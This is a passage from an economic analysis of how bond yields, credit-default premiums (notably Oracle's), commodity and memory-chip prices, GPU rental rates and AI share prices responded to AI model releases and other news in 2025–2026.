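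The evidence on expected inflation is also mixed. Kung, Lustig and Paron count lower expected inflation as support for their view, because good news about AI should make inflation less tempting for the government. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields, a common measure of expected inflation, fell at every maturity around slower releases but only at long maturities around faster ones.

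Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities around faster releases. Caballero's model predicts the opposite for the early years of a boom. The pattern looks more like investors expecting the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates soon. Stephen Miran, a former Fed governor, and Kevin Warsh, its current chair, have argued that AI lets the Fed keep rates lower because the economy can produce more without causing inflation. But the statements Christensen and Rudebusch cite are from 2025 and 2026, too late to explain the falls in 2023 and 2024. Ordinary news about the Fed's plans could also have produced the pattern if it coincided with some of the releases.

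Maresca's explanation is the hardest to test, because nobody can directly observe which households set bond prices. It does suggest why yields might rise around open-weight releases, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports they do. Free models may leave more of the gains with ordinary users and less with shareholders. But according to Maresca's abstract, the effect on yields is "muted" at all maturities even if people adopt AI very fast. Repeated falls of ten basis points would soon add up to more than a muted effect.

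### Why don't yields rise after slower releases?

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't clearly rise around the slower releases. None of these explanations easily accounts for that. In Kung, Lustig and Paron's calculation, good news has a larger effect than bad. An extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less lowers it by 87%. But this difference arises because a full point is a large change, and it would almost vanish for revisions of a hundredth of a point.

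Andrews and Farboodi reply that the slower releases may not have been bad news. They sort releases by a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level, which doesn't measure how capable AI will eventually become. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 fell around only one of the 13 slower releases. Other questions would be more relevant, such as when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year. But only 144 people had answered that one, compared with more than 1,900 for the main question.

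This reply makes it harder to explain why investors were pleasantly surprised so often. If they forecast well, their good and bad surprises should roughly balance, counting both size and frequency. But if even the slower releases were mildly good news, investors repeatedly underestimated AI for three years without learning to expect more. That is possible, since many experts did the same, but it is a lot to assume about one of the most closely watched markets in the world.

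The asymmetry may also be partly due to noise. With only 13 slower releases, the average change in the ten-year yield has a standard error of about 9 basis points, so a true rise of 10 basis points could easily go undetected.

### From doubt to taking AI seriously

Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation of the falling yields. In October 2025 they wrote that bond investors seemed "unconvinced that the technology will generate sustained or widespread growth", in an article that one outlet published as *Bond market signals blur AI's optimistic narrative* (2025). MIT Sloan also reported that investors might doubt AI would do much for living standards.

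The July 2026 version of their paper concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. It still gives slower growth as one reading, but adds the explanations by Maresca, Caballero, and Kung, Lustig and Paron, and says the data aren't enough to choose among them. The split between faster and slower releases makes the earlier reading harder to defend, because if yields fell when new models disappointed investors, they should have fallen most around the slower releases. Investors could still expect fast progress to leave most people with less to spend, but they would then be worried about AI's effect on incomes rather than doubting that AI will have much effect.

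## Company bonds, loans and default insurance

Lenders charge companies a credit spread on top of the government bond yield because companies are more likely to default. If a ten-year government bond yields 4.5% and a company's ten-year bond yields 6%, the spread is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points. News about AI can change either the government yield or the spread.

How far the price then moves depends on the bond's duration, which is the average time until its payments arrive, weighted by their present value. Duration is also roughly the percentage by which the price falls when the yield rises by one percentage point. Suppose the spread on a bond with a duration of seven years widens by 50 basis points. If government yields stay the same, the price falls by about 7 × 0.5 = 3.5%. If they fall by 10 basis points on the same news, the bond's yield rises by only 40 basis points and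 its price falls by about 2.8%.

A second measure is the yearly premium on a credit default swap, which insures against default. In late July 2026, a five-year swap on the software and cloud company Oracle cost 212 basis points, or about $212,000 a year to insure $10 million of its bonds, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). The premium is usually close to the spread, because an investor who holds a bond and insures it should earn about as much as on a government bond.

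### Why lenders and shareholders react differently

A company worth $100 million that owes $50 million has $50 million left for its shareholders. If AI doubles the company's value, the shareholders' stake triples to $150 million and the lenders still get $50 million. If the value falls to $74 million, the shareholders lose 52% and the lenders can still expect full repayment, though the company is now worth only $24 million more than it owes. If the value falls to $40 million, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose 20%.

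Lenders only need to be confident of getting their money back with interest, as Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (2025) explains, so they don't need AI to succeed spectacularly. Good news does little for them once repayment looks safe, but bad news can hurt them a lot if the borrower has little financial cushion.

An announcement can also help lenders at shareholders' expense. On 1 February 2026 Oracle announced a plan to raise $45 billion to $50 billion, about half from bonds and the rest from shares and share-linked securities. New shares dilute existing owners but give lenders more protection against losses. The premium on Oracle's default swaps fell by 17%, according to *Oracle's $45–50B Debt and Equity Plan Sends CDS 17% Lower*. Fortune (2026) reports that the shares rose about 2% on Monday but ended up lower after Oracle posted that it was highly confident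 OpenAI could meet its commitments.

### Oracle's premium, from 40 to 385 basis points

In September 2025 Oracle signed a $300 billion agreement to supply OpenAI with computing power, and it has to borrow to build the data centres. GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers* shows that Oracle owed $129.5 billion and held $31.9 billion in cash. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each held more cash than they owed.

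The premium for five-year insurance against an Oracle default rose from below 40 basis points at the end of July 2025 to around 120 by December, according to a Bank of England assessment quoted by The Edge Singapore. Spreads for financially solid US companies overall held steady, so lenders were worried about Oracle in particular, and their main concern seems to have been its borrowing. In November, when the premium was 125, analysts thought it could approach 200 if Oracle kept saying little about how it would pay for its plans, according to TechSpot.

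Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) reported that one of Oracle's 30-year bonds had by then fallen about 8% from its October peak, to 65 cents on the dollar. The bond must have cost only about 71 cents at its peak, so most of its discount to face value was already there. A bond that pays a low interest rate can trade far below face value even when investors don't fear default.

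In December 2025 Oracle disclosed much higher spending than investors expected. The spread on its bond due in 2055 widened by 20 basis points to 196, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). The news was about the cost of Oracle's AI investment, not about what AI could do or how many people wanted it.

The premium reached 198 on 27 March 2026, about the same as its record from the 2008 financial crisis. That month, a credit manager quoted by GMT8 Press said the rise reflected how much borrowing AI infrastructure would need rather than a poor opinion of Oracle's business. War in the Middle East probably contributed. In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that the war could tighten funding markets and strain AI borrowers, according to The New Arab.

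News about AI models played a clearer part in July. On Friday 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the premium on Oracle's default insurance rose about ten basis points to a record close of 198.23, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. On Monday the spread on Oracle's bond due in 2036 widened by about 9 basis points to 205, Thairath Online reports. A ten-year bond has a duration of about seven years, so holders lost roughly 0.6% of the bond's value.

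K3 worried Oracle's lenders but seems to have had little effect on Nvidia beyond the fall in the wider market. Nvidia can sell chips to many AI developers, whereas Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI, which K3 competes with. Cheap models could also lower the price companies will pay for computing.

The week before, S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. Lenders had already had several days to react to the downgrade, so K3 is a better explanation for Friday's rise, though the downgrade may have made them more sensitive to bad news. They were also worried about the number of new bonds, and Fortune (2026) reported that week that this pessimism was spreading to existing ones. The premium on SpaceX, which had just sold $25 billion of bonds, rose from 137 basis points in late June to 164 by about 21 July, according to GlobalCapital.

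A 17-point rise had taken Oracle's premium to 356 basis points by 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). It rose another 21 points to 384.87 on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) gives the weak debut of GPT-6.2 as the main cause of the shortfall, which makes this news about demand for AI. Oracle's shares fell 7.8%, while a 21-point rise in the spread would lower the price of a bond with a seven-year duration by only about 1.5%.

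Those two days, 17 July and 4 December, account for about 31 of the roughly 345 points that the premium gained after July 2025. Another 127 points or so came between late July and 24 November 2026. A rise spread over four months is hard to attribute to any one piece of news, and the effects of AI progress, demand and borrowing are hard to separate for a company that borrows to serve OpenAI. Most of the evidence also comes from press reports about single days, which don't subtract the change in other companies' premiums.

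### What the premium implies about default

The premium can be turned into a rough probability. Spinel Capital (2026), in *What the Bond Market Knows*, uses the standard assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default. The seller of a swap then loses 60 cents for each dollar insured. To break even, the seller needs

yearly premium = 0.6 × yearly chance of default

At 198 basis points, the yearly chance is 1.98/0.6 = 3.3%, which adds up to about 15% over five years.

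| Date | Premium, basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | Under 40 | Under $40,000 | Under 3.3% |
| December 2025 | About 120 | $120,000 | 10% |
| 17 July 2026 | 198 | $198,000 | 15% |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | $385,000 | 27% |

The true odds of default are probably lower than the premium implies, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. Banks that lend to build Oracle's data centres also buy its swaps to limit their own losses, and investors who doubt the AI boom buy them as a bet against it. Demand from both groups pushes up the premium.

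### CoreWeave and the size of the debt

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrows in the junk-bond market, where lenders charge more because they expect more defaults. On 28 April 2026 its bond due in 2031 fell to a record low of 98.63 cents on the dollar, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). An investor who had paid face value was down only 1.4%. CoreWeave had sold junk bonds twice that month, and other data-centre builders were borrowing too. With so many bonds for sale, buyers could demand higher yields even without bad news about AI.

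AI companies sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). That was about 8% of all bonds sold by non-financial companies, up from 4%. AI companies also owed $200 billion to private-credit funds, which lend directly to businesses. This debt made up 8% of the funds' loans.

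Borrowing grew even faster in 2026. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion in AI-related bonds and loans by late July, against $322 billion in all of 2025, according to Axios. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the pace of investment unprecedented, but finds little evidence so far that it is making borrowing harder for other companies or governments.

If all $489 billion had a duration of seven years, a 50-basis-point rise in spreads would cost lenders about $17 billion, or 3% of what Nvidia's shareholders lost on the day of the DeepSeek fall. Defaults would cost lenders much more. If Oracle defaulted on everything it owed and lenders recovered 40%, they would lose about $78 billion.

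### Loans to software companies

Faster progress in AI could ruin older software companies and leave their lenders with losses. Many of these companies borrowed from private-credit funds, and the loans looked safe because customers nearly always renewed their subscriptions.

In the model used earlier for the February 2026 fall in software shares, a 0.54% yearly chance that AI makes a product worthless lowers the share price by 16%. A lender who would recover nothing if that happened needs about 0.54 percentage points of extra yield to cover the same risk. A loan with five years left has a duration of about four years, so its price should fall by only about 2%. The fall would be larger for a company with heavy debts, because it might be unable to repay even if AI took only part of its revenue.

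Private loans rarely change hands, so they don't have daily market prices to compare with the news. Shares in listed investment firms that lend to software companies fell in the February sell-off, but they are an indirect measure because a firm that manages loans for clients can lose fees when clients withdraw their money, even if every borrower repays.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) gives better evidence that lenders were worried. Investors had become more pessimistic about private credit before the Middle East war began in late February, so the war can't explain the initial change in mood. They were worried partly about loans to companies that AI could disrupt, such as software firms, but they also doubted whether funds were valuing their loans correctly and could sell them quickly.

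Withdrawal requests were high at several funds open to individual investors, and by July some funds were limiting withdrawals. In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed private credit among the weaknesses that were growing but might be less urgent than others, such as high government debt.

None of this shows that AI has caused software companies to default. A borrower can keep paying interest for years while it loses customers, then fail when the loan falls due and no lender will refinance it. BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* reports that the riskiest borrowers have a lot of debt to refinance in the coming years. If AI is doing lasting damage to software companies, defaults may not rise much until that debt falls due.

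### Company spreads around model releases

The bond-yield study by Andrews and Farboodi also covers credit spreads for a broad group of financially solid US companies. Spreads widened by a statistically significant amount around the 13 slower releases. They narrowed by less around the 17 faster releases, and that change could easily be due to chance.

This would make sense if disappointing progress makes lenders worry about repayment and good progress does little to reassure them. But they would have to be worried about the economy in general, because AI companies issued only a small share of all company bonds for most of the study period.

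The result also bears on the theory that good news about AI lowers government yields by making government debt safer. If the theory is right and companies' own default risk stayed the same, their spreads should have widened around faster releases. They didn't, but good news might also make some companies safer, which would hide the effect.

The spread is the difference between company and government yields, so it can widen even if lenders don't demand more from companies. Around the slower releases, company yields stayed close to their usual path and government yields fell slightly, though neither change was significant. Part of the widening may therefore have come from the fall in government yields.

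The finding could also be luck. Andrews and Farboodi checked eight other kinds of market data, including exchange rates and trading volumes, for both faster and slower releases. That makes 16 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. They checked whether a few unusual dates could explain their main result, but only for government bonds. With 13 slower releases, one or two episodes of financial stress could shift average spreads a lot.

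Individual borrowers can also react differently from the average company. The premium for insuring Oracle's debt against default rose after the release of Kimi K3, an impressive model from a competitor of Oracle's most important customer. The companies in the study were safer than most software companies that borrow from private-credit funds, so their spreads are weak evidence about those loans.

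## Electricity, fuel, metals, memory chips and rented computing

Much of the money that AI companies borrow pays for data centres, which need electricity, copper, memory chips and AI processors. If investors expect people to use less AI, or each use to need less computing, they should also expect lower demand for these inputs. The effect on prices depends on the share of each input that goes to data centres, which is small for some inputs.

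A spot price is the price for delivery now, and a futures price is one agreed today for delivery on a later date. Copper's spot and futures prices tend to move together because copper is cheap to store, and owners who expect a lower price later will sell now. Electricity is hard to store, so its spot price depends mostly on today's weather and power plants. Only contracts for later years can reflect how many data centres people expect.

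A producer's share price usually moves more than the price of what it sells. If a power company sells electricity for $50 a megawatt-hour at a cost of $30, a 10% fall in the selling price cuts its profit by 25%. Much of what reporters describe as commodity prices reacting to AI news is a move in producers' shares.

### Power producers on 27 January 2025

On the day Nvidia fell 17% over DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, several power companies fell even further. Vistra fell 28%, its worst day ever, and lost $18.4 billion of market value, while Constellation lost $22.8 billion, according to Energy Connects' *DeepSeek’s Promise of Energy Efficiency Darkens Power Stocks* (2025). Most of the figures below come from Good (2025) for S&P Global, and the GE Vernova figure comes from iTiger's *AI power stocks attempt rebound as DeepSeek release casts 'uncertainty' over industry*.

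| Type of company | Moves on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Independent power producers | Vistra −28%, Talen −21.6%, Constellation −21%, TransAlta −20.6%, Capital Power −17%, NRG −13.2% |
| Developers of new reactors | NuScale −27.5%, Oklo −25.6% |
| Power equipment | GE Vernova −21% |
| Owners of regulated utilities | Public Service Enterprise Group −6.8%, Entergy −4.5% |

The wider market's small fall explains little of this. The pattern also fits the news about DeepSeek. Regulators set most of what a regulated utility can charge, so its profits depend less on a boom in demand. Entergy planned to build gas plants for a $10 billion Meta data centre, yet its shares lost less than a quarter as much as Constellation's.

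The contracts that investors hoped for explain much of why companies selling electricity to data centres fell further than the company selling them chips. Utility Dive reports that the investment bank Jefferies had based its target price for Constellation on a 50% chance of selling three quarters of its nuclear output at $80 a megawatt-hour. If any output sold outside those contracts brings in $50 a megawatt-hour and costs are $30, the expected price is $61.25 and the expected profit is $31.25. Cutting the chance of the contracts to 25% lowers the expected profit to about $25.60, a drop of 18%, which is close to Constellation's actual fall.

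After the sell-off, Vistra still traded at 46 times its earnings and Constellation at 31 times, the two highest ratios in an index of utilities that averaged just under 24. Vistra and Talen shares still cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. Evercore ISI analysts therefore seem to have overstated the sell-off's effect when they wrote that it had in effect removed everything data centres had added to these share prices.

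Vistra, Constellation and NRG recovered part of their losses on Tuesday, and GE Vernova gained nearly 4%. JPMorgan's analyst called the sell-off overdone, arguing that cheaper AI should lead more people to use it, the same argument others made for Nvidia. Vistra, Constellation and GE Vernova had all reached record highs the week before, so some investors may have been taking profits after a long rise.

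### Gas, uranium and copper

Natural gas prices also fell sharply that day, but mostly because of the weather. The contract for February delivery fell 8.4%, to $3.69 per million British thermal units, and the March contract fell 5.8%. MNI's *Natural Gas End of Day Summary* (2025) attributes the fall to forecasts of warmer weather. US gas demand had already dropped 22% from its peak six days earlier, during a very cold January.

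DeepSeek was more likely to have moved the contracts for later years. Josh Garcia, a gas analyst at Energy Aspects, said in Rigzone's *Why Has the USA Natural Gas Price Dropped Lately?* (2025) that the weather explained the fall in the nearest contract, while later ones had sold off because of DeepSeek and the Trump administration's pause in federal grants. The fall in those later contracts was small. On 28 January the contract for January 2026 lost 1.7%, while the February contract lost another 4.5%, according to MNI.

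Gas prices can move much further than this without any news about AI. On 2 February 2026, a change in weather forecasts cut the price of the nearest futures contract by 25.7%, the largest one-day fall since 1995, according to Transport Topics' *Natural Gas Futures Cool on Warmer Outlook*.

Shares in uranium producers can fall much further than the price of uranium. Marquitz (2025), in *Nuclear Stocks and Uranium Stocks Got Crushed Today*, reports that Cameco, the largest North American producer, closed 15.1% lower on 27 January and that three funds of uranium shares lost 10% to 11%. The metal fell $3.90 that night, or about 5.5%, to $67.30 a pound, according to The Northern Miner's *Uranium price falls as DeepSeek disrupts tech*. That drop would lower profits by 15% for a miner with costs of $45 a pound.

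The shares fell first, though, so the uranium price can't have caused their fall. The falling shares may instead have frightened uranium sellers. Very little uranium trades on the spot market, which had only 21 deals in the previous week, so a few nervous sellers could move the price. The price had also dropped by $2.65 earlier that week.

There was also competing news about supply. Capital Brief's *Uranium miners sink as Inkai resumes production* reports that Cameco's joint venture in Kazakhstan had restarted its mine, which would put more uranium on the market. Three Australian miners fell by between 10% and 17% after the two pieces of news. BMO Capital Markets did not change its forecast of demand from reactors to 2030, because the forecast was based on reactors under construction in China. Cameco's shares recovered very little of their loss on Tuesday, rising 1.2%.

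DeepSeek probably had even less effect on the price of copper. By 3:30 am London time on 27 January, copper had fallen only 0.3%, which Business Recorder's *London copper slips as dollar firms amid rising Trump tariff worries* attributed to a stronger dollar and Trump's threat of tariffs on Colombia. Copper ended the day 2% lower. *Copper hit by US tech sell off* attributes the fall to DeepSeek, which is possible because most of the fall came later in the day, when investors were selling technology shares most heavily. But China had also reported that its factory activity shrank in January, and Chinese factories use a lot of copper.

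On Tuesday copper rose 0.6% in New York and fell 0.9% in London, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Copper rises in US and slips in London after Trump tariff threat* (2025). Trump had said on Monday that he would put tariffs on copper imports. A tariff makes copper already in the US more valuable and leaves more for buyers elsewhere, which explains why the two prices moved in opposite directions. Lower demand from data centres would have pushed both down. Zinc, which has little to do with AI, also fell, by 1.9%.

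Copper was still close to a three-week low when Business Recorder published *LME copper hovers near 3-week low as US tariff risks weigh* (2025). The price rose 13.9% between 28 November 2025 and 2 January 2026, but Argus attributes this to interest-rate cuts and to traders shipping copper to the US in case of tariffs.

### Memory chips and TurboQuant

AI servers need a lot of memory, and spending on them caused a shortage of memory chips, so chip prices and the makers' profits jumped. By 25 March 2026, shares in the two big South Korean makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had risen more than 50% since New Year, according to Catenaa's *Memory Chip Losses Deepen As Google Publicized Breakthrough* (2026).

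On 24 March Google publicised TurboQuant, a method that can compress a language model's key-value cache to a sixth of its size. The cache stores intermediate results while the model handles a request. TurboQuant doesn't shrink the model's parameters, which also have to fit in memory. If the cache took up a third of the memory in AI servers, the method would reduce the total by 28%.

Memory shares fell for two days. On 26 March SK Hynix lost over 6% and Samsung 4.7%, and during US trading Micron was down 7.2% and SanDisk 10.1%, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*. Micron fell for six straight days, losing more than 20% in total, and Benzinga's *Micron Stock's Rally Looked Unstoppable* (2026) calls TurboQuant the trigger.

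The dates don't support that. A run of six losses up to 26 March must have started on 19 March, three trading days before the announcement and the day after Micron reported very good results. Stocktwits' *MU Stock Selloff Intensifies After Google’s TurboQuant Rollout, Debt Buyback* (2026) also counts 25 March as the fifth day of losses and mentions that Micron was buying back debt. The 7.2% loss on 26 March was only about a third of the six-day total. TurboQuant probably made the slide worse, but investors were already selling.

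The fall continued as technology shares dropped broadly. By 31 March, Micron was about 30% below its price at the time of its results, according to Malik's *Memory Chip Stocks Retreat Amid Google's TurboQuant Threat, Broader Tech Selloff* (2026). GMT Eight's *The “Google Panic” In Memory Stocks* (2026) argues that the memory industry's usual cycle of shortage and surplus explains the fall better than TurboQuant does.

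All of these moves were in shares. Reports from that week describe high and rising chip prices, and none mentions a fall in the price of memory itself. A quick fall would have been surprising, since large customers buy most of their memory under contracts that fix the price for weeks or months. In a shortage, buyers who couldn't get enough memory before can also take any that compression frees up. The fall in shares therefore shows that investors worried about later years, not that TurboQuant made memory cheaper.

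### The price of renting an AI chip

The rental price of a processor has the most direct link to AI use. Companies can rent an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, by the hour. *AquiLLM* (2026) found list prices in September 2026 of $1.99 to $3.49 an hour at RunPod, a specialist provider, and close to $7 at Microsoft and Amazon. An index of computing prices therefore depends heavily on which providers it includes.

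Rental prices have not collapsed since DeepSeek. In December 2024, the company estimated its training cost by assuming a price of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A product linked to H100 rental prices from the index company Ornn reached a record $2.94 on 25 May 2026 and then fell by between 3% and 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). Cheaper and better models could keep prices high by increasing total demand for computing, but so could a slow supply of new chips.

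One peak is not enough to show how rental prices usually respond to model releases. An event study would need the index's daily values around many releases. Even then, it might find little effect, because nobody can store an hour of computing for later use. Today's rental price depends on how many chips are free today, so a release that changes what people expect for 2028 could leave it unchanged.

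Futures prices would show those expectations. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), a large US derivatives exchange, announced contracts on the rental prices of the H100 and the newer B200, each covering a month's rent. It planned to start trading on 5 October, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator.

In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC agrees that futures could reveal what traders expect of AI demand, but it isn't satisfied that the underlying prices are reliable. It says that companies mostly set computing prices in private deals, that prices vary greatly by provider and region, and that a few dominant companies might be able to manipulate them. It has these concerns even though the market is large. An estimate it cites puts the value of a year's AI computing at between $430 billion and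 $1.3 trillion.

CME missed its October date, as Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* had reported it would. In November the regulator extended its review by at least another 60 days, so trading can't begin before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). CME's chief executive complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026).

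### If data centres grew half as much

A simple calculation shows how much AI news could matter for each input. Suppose some news convinces everyone that data centres' use of an input will grow half as much by 2030 as they had thought. Then

fall in total 2030 demand = ½ × (expected growth in data centres' use) / (expected total demand in 2030)

Utility Dive cites two forecasts for US electricity. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, forecast that data centres' share of demand could double to 9% by 2030, and the consulting firm ICF expected total demand to grow by 2% a year. On these forecasts, if total demand was 100 in 2024, it would be about 113 in 2030, and data centres' use would rise from 4.5 to 10.1. If data centres' use grew by only half as much, total demand in 2030 would be 2.8 lower, a reduction of 2.5%.

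Jefferies attributed a larger share to data centres. It said AI made up about 75% of US demand forecasts, which must mean 75% of the forecast growth. At that share, the fall in total demand would be 4.2%.

The last three rows of the table use round numbers chosen for illustration, not forecasts. Total demand today is 100 in every row.

| Input | Data centres' use today | Their expected use in 2030 | Expected total in 2030 | Fall in 2030 total if their growth halves |
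|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity, 9% share | 4.5 | 10.1 | 113 | 2.5% |
| US electricity, 75% of growth | 4.5 | 14.0 | 113 | 4.2% |
| Copper | 1 | 2.3 | 113 | 0.6% |
| Memory chips | 30 | 90 | 160 | 19% |
| Rented AI chips | 100 | 300 | 300 | 33% |

Prices can change by a larger percentage than demand does. If a 1% lower price offsets a 0.5% drop in demand, because buyers use more and producers supply less, prices fall by twice the percentage in the last column. Copper would become about 1% cheaper and electricity 5% to 8% cheaper. Copper fell 2% on 27 January 2025, which is too much for DeepSeek's effect on data centres alone to explain, even if traders had been certain that data centres would grow half as much. If data centres use twice as much copper as assumed in the table, that effect could just about explain the fall, but only if traders were certain of the slower growth.

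A reaction is even less likely to show up in the price of the nearest gas contract. Gas plants generate roughly 40% of US electricity and burn roughly 40% of the country's gas. So if gas plants would otherwise have made all of the electricity that data centres no longer needed, total gas demand in 2030 would also be about 2.5% to 4% lower. That is much smaller than the 22% change in gas demand that the weather had caused in six days.

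Memory chips and rented computing are more exposed than fuel and metals, because AI accounts for so much of the demand that a change in its growth could easily move prices by tens of percent. During a shortage, the effect might take months to appear. Electricity falls between the two groups, and national averages hide large regional differences. PJM, the grid operator with proportionally the most data centres, had raised its forecast of yearly growth in winter peak demand from 1.8% to 3.2% shortly before R1 came out. News that data centres will need less power could lower prices there for years ahead while hardly changing them in regions with few data centres.

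## Large swings in AI shares without news of progress

AI shares can swing widely without any news of AI progress. In 2026, large swings followed an invented scenario, a very long rally, a company's forecast of its own sales and an election. Some of these moves may have come from sentiment, meaning changes in investors' mood or appetite for risk that aren't based on new information about future payments.

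### An invented crisis

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026, is written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, very capable AI agents replace large numbers of office workers, who then stop spending. The damage starts at software companies and spreads to businesses that depend on customers' habits, such as card networks and delivery apps, and then to banks and the whole economy.

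On Monday Capital One lost more than 8%, American Express more than 7%, DoorDash more than 6% and Mastercard more than 5%, according to Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears*. The S&P 500 fell 1%, an ordinary one-day move.

A hypothetical memo contained no new information about what AI could do, so if it caused these falls, it did so by shifting investors' attention. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

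The main rival explanation is President Trump's new tariff on imports, which he had raised from 10% to 15% on Saturday. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, put the tariffs first and competition from AI second, and didn't mention the scenario. But a tariff on goods gives investors no obvious reason to sell Mastercard faster than the rest of the market. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, adds that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before it fell, although investors had known about the tariff for two days.

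They could also have read the scenario on Sunday, so the late start counts a little against both explanations. But the scenario was still spreading on Monday. Sosnick, a strategist at a large broker, had never heard of Citrini before that day and knew the scenario only from news articles. The scenario probably caused much of the fall in payment and delivery shares and only a small part of the fall in the S&P 500.

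Investors were already nervous. Sosnick had written almost two weeks earlier that they had stopped asking which companies AI would help and were looking for ones it would ruin. The selling had moved from software companies to insurance brokers, wealth managers, property brokers and logistics companies. The same memo might have had no effect six months earlier.

### IBM and COBOL

IBM fell 13.1% the same day, its largest daily fall since October 2000. Many accounts include this fall in the Citrini sell-off, but that Monday Anthropic also published *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026), a post about COBOL programs, many of which run on IBM's large computers. Anthropic said its coding tool could automate most of the work of understanding these programs, so that companies could replace them "in quarters instead of years". *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (Thomas, 2026) and *Stock Market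 Update* both link IBM's fall to this post.

The size of IBM's fall supports the view that the COBOL post contributed to it. Oracle and Adobe lost a little over 4% that day, and Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft a little over 3%. A similar fall at IBM would have been about 4%, which leaves roughly nine percentage points that the post could explain. However, Atlassian, which sells project management software, lost more than 10% without being an obvious target of the post, so a very large fall was possible that day without any news about COBOL.

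The post also contained little new information. IBM already sold its own AI tools for updating COBOL programs, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and Anthropic had held a webinar on modernising old code in January. IBM replied that moving the code doesn't replicate its decades of work fitting its hardware and software together, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*.

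IBM's shares were already falling fast. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, puts the loss for February at 27% including that Monday, so the shares must have lost about 16% in the three weeks before. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the time Anthropic published its post could show whether the post started Monday's fall. Without that comparison, IBM is a poor example of a share that fell because of either fiction or progress.

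### Chip shares in June and July

Two falls in early summer had even less to do with any particular news. On Tuesday 23 June 2026 a large fund of chip shares was down 7.1% during trading, and the memory maker SanDisk was down 12.2%. ABC News' *AI stock slump raises question if investors are taking profits* (2026) quotes an analyst at the broker Edward Jones who saw "no clear catalyst" and thought investors were taking profits after a strong rally.

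Investors had profits to take. SanDisk shares had risen more than 700% since New Year. Shares in the chip designer Marvell had more than tripled, going from about 30 to nearly 100 times the company's yearly earnings. Investors were also asking whether Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would ever earn back the $720 billion they might spend that year, but investors had been asking that for months.

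The next fall came a week later. The Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 6.3% on Wednesday 1 July and 5.4% on Thursday, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026). Compounded, the two losses come to 11.4%. Micron fell more than 10% on Wednesday. Yet the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, closed at a record on Thursday, helped by a 5% rise in Apple.

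Constantin attributes the swing to investors rotating from companies that build AI infrastructure into software companies ahead of quarterly results. The rise in other shares fits this and rules out a general panic. But "rotation" only describes the price moves and doesn't explain why they happened that Wednesday. A weak jobs report made a rise in interest rates less likely, which should have helped chip shares.

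The timing of the fall is a better clue to its cause. Wednesday was the first trading day after a half-year in which the index had gained more than 80%, and fund managers often rebalance their holdings around such dates. Profit-taking is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown that it caused the fall. Even after the fall, the index was about 60% above its level at New Year.

### Nvidia's sales forecast

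Nvidia's gain on 27 August 2026 has a much better explanation, because the shares rose immediately after the company itself issued a forecast about revenue, which shareholders care about. It forecast growth of about 70% in its 2028 financial year, and the shares rose 8.7%, adding $442 billion to its market value, according to 郑.

The forecast was partly news about adoption, because faster growth in chip sales implies that customers expect to use more AI. But it contained no new evidence about what AI models could do. The dollar gain was three quarters as large as Nvidia's loss on the day of the DeepSeek fall, and the percentage gain was much larger than the 3.4% loss after Amodei's call for a slowdown. An ordinary financial report can therefore move an AI share more than some of the most widely discussed AI news.

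### The November elections

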